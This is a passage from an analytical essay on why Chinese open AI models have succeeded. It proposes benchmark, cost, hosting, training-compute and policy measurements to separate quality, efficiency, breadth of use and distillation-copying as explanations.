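The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that has built Qwen deep into its products may need months to replace it, but many developers can switch models easily, and in early December they were doing so. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* show that use of Tencent's Hy4 flash fell 65 percent in a week while use of Claude Opus 5.5 rose 46 percent. American open models are competing for the same users. Nvidia's free Nemotron 3 Ultra was in the top ten, and Amazon's Ergo handled 2.5 trillion tokens within days of its release.

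The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Beijing couldn't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so its leverage would come from withholding newer versions. How much that matters depends on whether Chinese labs keep making better open models than anyone else.

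## Measurements that would tell the explanations apart

Whether Chinese labs keep making the best open models depends partly on what has made their models good so far. Most of the figures in this debate fit every explanation, so they can't show which is right. For example, downloads of Chinese models would rise if the models were excellent, if they were cheap to run, or if their developers had copied Claude.

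The explanation based on efficiency and wide use is easier to test in two parts, because a country with enough chips could spread AI widely even with inefficient models. The table labels the four resulting explanations quality, efficiency, breadth and copying.

| Measurement | Quality | Efficiency | Breadth | Copying | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard new tasks, no cost limit | China level | China behind | China behind | China behind, most of all where American filters block answers | Quality against the rest |
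| Same tasks, fixed budget | No prediction | China ahead | No prediction | China ahead | Whether China is more efficient, but not why |
| Tokens per chip, same model and chips | Operators equal | Chinese operators ahead, if their skill is in running models | No prediction | Operators equal | Operating skill against model design |
| Training compute at equal capability and date | No prediction | China uses less | No prediction | China uses less | Nothing between efficiency and copying |
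| Useful work done in each country | No prediction | More than China's chip count suggests | China level or ahead on ordinary tasks | No prediction | Whether wide use makes up for fewer chips |
| Progress without American models' answers | Continues | Continues | No prediction | Slows | Copying against quality and efficiency |
| Scores on familiar public tests | High | High | Good enough | High | Nothing |
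| Downloads and tokens | Rising | Rising | Rising | Rising | Nothing |

Efficiency and copying are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because copying a model through distillation also reduces the compute a lab needs. Several explanations could be partly right, so it is often more useful to measure the size of each effect than to pick a single explanation.

### Hard new tasks with no cost limit

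*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is close to what we need to compare model quality. Accounting experts invented ten companies, filled their books with deliberate errors, and wrote 160 private tasks about them.

The choice of tasks could still favor one country. Benchek and colleagues filtered their pool for tasks on which three American models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored low. This may have lowered the scores of later models from the same families, which would make Chinese models look closer than they are. Even so, GLM-5.2 finished more than 13 points behind Claude Fable 5. A test meant to compare countries should fix its tasks before any model attempts them.

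To test models with no cost limit, an evaluator should try several generous token budgets and use each model's best result. Three models did slightly better with a cap of 5 million tokens than with no cap, apparently because without one they kept exploring after they had found their best answer.

New tasks don't stay new for long, so evaluators need an easy way to make more. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) run a working scientific or engineering program under different settings. They show the AI six of the results and ask it to write a program that behaves the same way. Then they grade that program on three settings the AI hasn't seen.

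The same method could test for contamination, meaning that a model had already trained on the questions. An evaluator could publish one set of tasks, keep another of equal difficulty unpublished, and test models released later on both. If scores dropped more from the published set to the unpublished one for Chinese models than for American models of similar ability, that would be good evidence that Chinese developers prepare more for public tests.

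### The same tasks on a fixed budget

Benchek and colleagues also ran their tasks with budgets from $1 to $50 per task. At $1, Fable 5 scored 11.8 percent and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2 percent. At $50, Fable 5 led 55.2 to 51.9 percent. All five models tested were American. Adding Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would directly test whether Chinese models do more for the same money.

Comparing models at a single budget can be misleading because developers can train a model for brevity, which can make it look more efficient at small budgets and less efficient at large ones. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), an ordinary model solved none of the competition mathematics problems at the smallest budget and 78 percent at the largest. A version trained to answer within about 4,000 tokens solved 17 percent at the smallest budget and 48 percent at the largest.

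Evaluators also have to decide which tasks to count. CAISI compares costs on tasks that both models solve, which leaves out the harder tasks that only one of them can do. *Claw-Eval* (2026) instead gives each model three attempts at every task and calculates

cost per reliably solved task = 3 × cost per attempt ÷ share of tasks solved all three times

By this measure, DeepSeek V3.2 cost $0.50 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost $2.69, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the cheapest of the seven models listed, at $0.31.

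Release dates also affect price comparisons. According to estimates cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of a fixed level of capability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. At those rates, a model released three months after its rival would be about 1.7 to 5.5 times cheaper even if both developers were equally efficient.

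Setting the budget in compute instead of dollars avoids the profit margins and subsidies included in prices. On the same compute budget, V4.1 Flash could write about 6.5 times as many tokens as K3, because it uses far fewer active parameters. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, because their developers keep the parameter counts secret. For now, outsiders could compare Chinese open models with American open models such as Amazon's Ergo, but that leaves out the strongest American models.

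A time limit is a poor substitute for a compute budget. Li and colleagues, several of whom work at Tencent, gave models three hours per task. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 came fourth, but it would have come ninth with one hour. Hy4 typically needed fewer steps to solve a task than GPT-5.6 Sol (58 compared with 68), but its steps averaged 141 seconds. A step can be slow because the model is large or because the server is busy, and results under a time limit don't show which.

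### The same model on the same chips

Open weights make it possible to measure a model's design separately from the skill of the company running it. Suppose DeepSeek and an American host each run both V4 Pro and Ergo on the same number of Nvidia H200 chips, with identical requests and the same speed for every user. If DeepSeek gets more tokens per chip from both models, it is better at running models. If V4 Pro solves more tasks per chip-hour than Ergo at both companies, it has the more efficient design.

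A comparison between countries would need more than one host from each. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and found that their scores differed by up to 4.8 points and their estimated energy use per correct answer by a factor of 6.2. With only one host per country, differences this large between companies could easily be mistaken for differences between countries.

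Existing comparisons of hosts mostly measure what a customer sees. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) estimated that sending requests for DeepSeek V3.2 to well-chosen hosts, instead of DeepSeek's own service, would have raised average speed by about 90 percent. But a host can give each customer faster answers by serving fewer customers per chip, so the higher speed isn't evidence that the other hosts were more efficient.

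The evaluator would also have to check that every host was running the same model, since some may store the parameters in fewer bits to save money. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to do this. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B themselves, sent the same 2,000 prompts to five public services offering it, and measured how far each service's tokens departed from those their own copy would have produced. The size of the departure varied substantially between services. A large departure suggests that a host uses different settings, though its answers aren't necessarily worse.

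### Training compute at equal capability and date

Training skill can be compared by how much compute developers used to train equally capable models released at about the same time. Few such pairs exist, but some models released close together used nearly equal compute, so their capabilities can be compared instead. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out 11 days apart in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training them took 4.8 × 10²⁴ and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively. Qwen scored 145.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and gpt-oss scored 140.8, but their margins of error overlap.

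The comparison again depends heavily on which American model is chosen. xAI's Grok 4, also released in July 2025, scored 147.4, close to Qwen's result, but Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it took about a hundred times as much compute.

Using many models reduces this problem. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They fitted an equation to scores on MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test:

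log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures methods that the whole industry adopted, so it corrects for release dates. A developer effect of *v* is worth as much as multiplying training compute by

10^(*v*/0.79)

DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 relative to small developers is equivalent to 2.3 times the compute, Alibaba's 0.67 to 7 times, and OpenAI's 0.81 to about 10 times. OpenAI's figure is so uncertain that its true efficiency could be below DeepSeek's. These results don't show a clear advantage for either country, and they leave out reasoning models, where much of the recent progress has been.

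The developer effect also includes any gains from copying. Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" as part of a developer's efficiency, so a lab that distilled Claude would appear more skillful. To separate copying from skill, a lab would have to train the same model twice with equal compute, once with answers from another company's model in the data and once without. A research group could try this on a small model with an open-weight teacher, but the result might not hold for a model as large as K3.

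A fair comparison would also include the compute needed to run each model, since developers can trade training compute against it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold.

### Two countries with invented numbers

The four-factor identity for useful work can also show how the choice of tasks reverses a comparison between countries. In the example below, Country A has six times as many chips as Country B and a better model, while B keeps its chips busier and gets more tokens from each. The solve rates come from CAISI's formula for the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the other inputs are invented.

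| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 600 | 100 |
| Share in use | 50% | 75% |
| Tokens per busy chip per hour | 1 million | 6 million |
| Total tokens per hour | 300 million | 450 million |
| Attempts per hour, at 40,000 tokens each | 7,500 | 11,250 |
| Easy tasks solved per hour (A succeeds 99.1%, B 90%) | 7,400 | 10,100 |
| Medium tasks solved per hour (A 92.6%, B 50%) | 6,900 | 5,600 |
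| Hard tasks solved per hour (A 58.2%, B 10%) | 4,400 | 1,100 |

Each of the last three rows assumes that the country works only on tasks of that row's difficulty. On easy tasks, B does over a third more useful work than A, even though it has a sixth as many chips. On hard tasks, A does about four times as much useful work as B.

B makes 1.5 times as many attempts as A, so it solves more tasks whenever its model's chance of success is more than two thirds of A's. With this gap in ability, B leads on tasks its model solves more than about 64 percent of the time, and A leads on harder ones.

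B's lead on easy tasks also depends on its sixfold advantage in tokens per chip. If each of its chips produced 4 million tokens an hour instead of 6 million, both countries would make 7,500 attempts, and A would lead at every level of difficulty. Anyone comparing useful work in China and the United States therefore has to measure all four factors and say which tasks count.

### The chip rule and the action against distillation

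In the autumn of 2026, American AI companies made it harder for Chinese labs to collect answers from American models, and the US government restricted the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. These changes amount to a natural experiment, because the four views predict different things about the next Chinese models.

| View | If labs lose American models' answers | If labs lose rented chips |
|---|---|---|
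| Quality | New flagships match the best public American models on hard tasks | New flagships still match them, perhaps on a slower schedule |
| Efficiency | The lag at release hardly changes | Releases slow, but the lag grows less than the lost compute would suggest |
| Breadth | Use keeps growing even if the lag grows | Use keeps growing on Chinese chips and at foreign hosts |
| Copying | The lag grows, most at the labs that distilled most | The lag grows further if labs need compute to replace copied data |

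Continued growth in use would be consistent with every explanation, so the lag at release is a more useful measure. It also distinguishes a slower release schedule from weaker models, while an average lag over the year would combine the two.

Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be the first test. The Business Times reported that Z.ai had planned to release the roughly 3-trillion-parameter model in November. An unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to more effective safeguards against distillation. That fits the copying view, though it is one person's account of one model. The same person said the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

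On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If held-out tests confirmed this, it would support the efficiency view, unless distilled data produced part of the gain.

The effects of the chip rule will take longer to appear. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, so labs will have trained any model released this winter mostly under the old conditions. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months, and K3 came out in July. A successor in January would therefore be weak evidence about the rule. If Moonshot starts its next model after February and keeps to its usual pace, the first one trained entirely under the new conditions would arrive around August. The rule could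 change before then, since Morrison Foerster reports that BIS is accepting comments until January 19.

The main difficulty is that both restrictions arrived together, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes, so either could be the cause if the next flagship models are late or weak. The restrictions may also make each other worse, because a lab that can't collect answers from Claude needs more compute to generate and check its own training data, just when it has less.

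Comparing labs could help, because they differ in how much they depend on distillation and on rented chips. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges Anthropic counted, while DeepSeek accounted for very few and plans a large data center with Huawei chips. If distillation matters most, MiniMax should fall further behind than DeepSeek. If rented chips matter most, the labs that rent the most abroad should fall behind, whether or not they distilled.

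But outsiders know little about how much compute each lab rents, and US agencies also accuse DeepSeek of distilling other companies' models. The US government says Moonshot both distilled American models and rented foreign chips, so its case doesn't help separate the causes.

Other factors could hide an effect. Labs may still have answers they collected earlier, and they can distill one another's open models. Smuggling, legal H200 sales or faster production at Huawei could replace some of the lost compute. The lag could also shrink because American companies held back their best models. Supporters of each view could make the test more convincing by publishing their forecasts before the next flagship models come out.

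### The missing data

Better tests would still leave gaps that only companies and governments can fill.

| Missing figure | Who has it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train each model | Developers and the cloud companies they rent from | Compare the developer's figure with parameters, training tokens and billed chip-hours |
| Share of chips in use | Data-center operators | Compare the site's electricity use with what its chips would draw at full load |
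| Tokens served | Developers and hosts | Audit server logs, or divide revenue by the average price per token |
| Strength of internal models | Developers and any government testers they work with | Let CAISI or UK AISI run private tests and publish the dates and scores later |
| Distilled data used in training | Chinese labs; American companies see only the requests | Let an auditor compare the training data with the American companies' logs |

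The largest gap in the training compute data is on the American side. Mertens and colleagues had to use an outside website's estimates for large closed models. They found the same general pattern without those estimates, but this result can't be used to judge how efficient the excluded models were. OpenAI and Anthropic could close much of the gap by publishing the total training compute for each of their older models, which would reveal little about their current methods.

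The new chip rule may produce some data on Chinese labs' compute. BIS could learn from license applications which foreign data centers serve Chinese companies and how much compute they provide. Exporters must also report certain sales to American-owned buyers in the five countries the rule singles out. BIS might not publish these records, which would omit smuggled chips and sites below the rule's threshold.

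Electricity records would be an easy first check for idle chips, because a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. But chips draw power during failed training runs too, so an auditor would also need the operator's job records to tell whether the work was useful.

Token counts are commercially sensitive even for companies that publish research about them. Li and colleagues, who work for the company behind the AI Ping measuring service, gave each model's share of requests but withheld the totals. Dividing revenue by price gives only a rough estimate of token use, since it misses free chatbots and models that companies run privately.

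Labs have the most reason to keep the strength of their internal models secret, because a score can show rivals what is now possible. A lab could instead let a testing agency run the test itself, seal and date the score, and publish it when the model comes out or after a fixed delay. Outsiders would learn the size of the gap months late, but they could tell how much of the public lag came from release decisions. Labs in both countries would have to trust the agency with their unreleased models.
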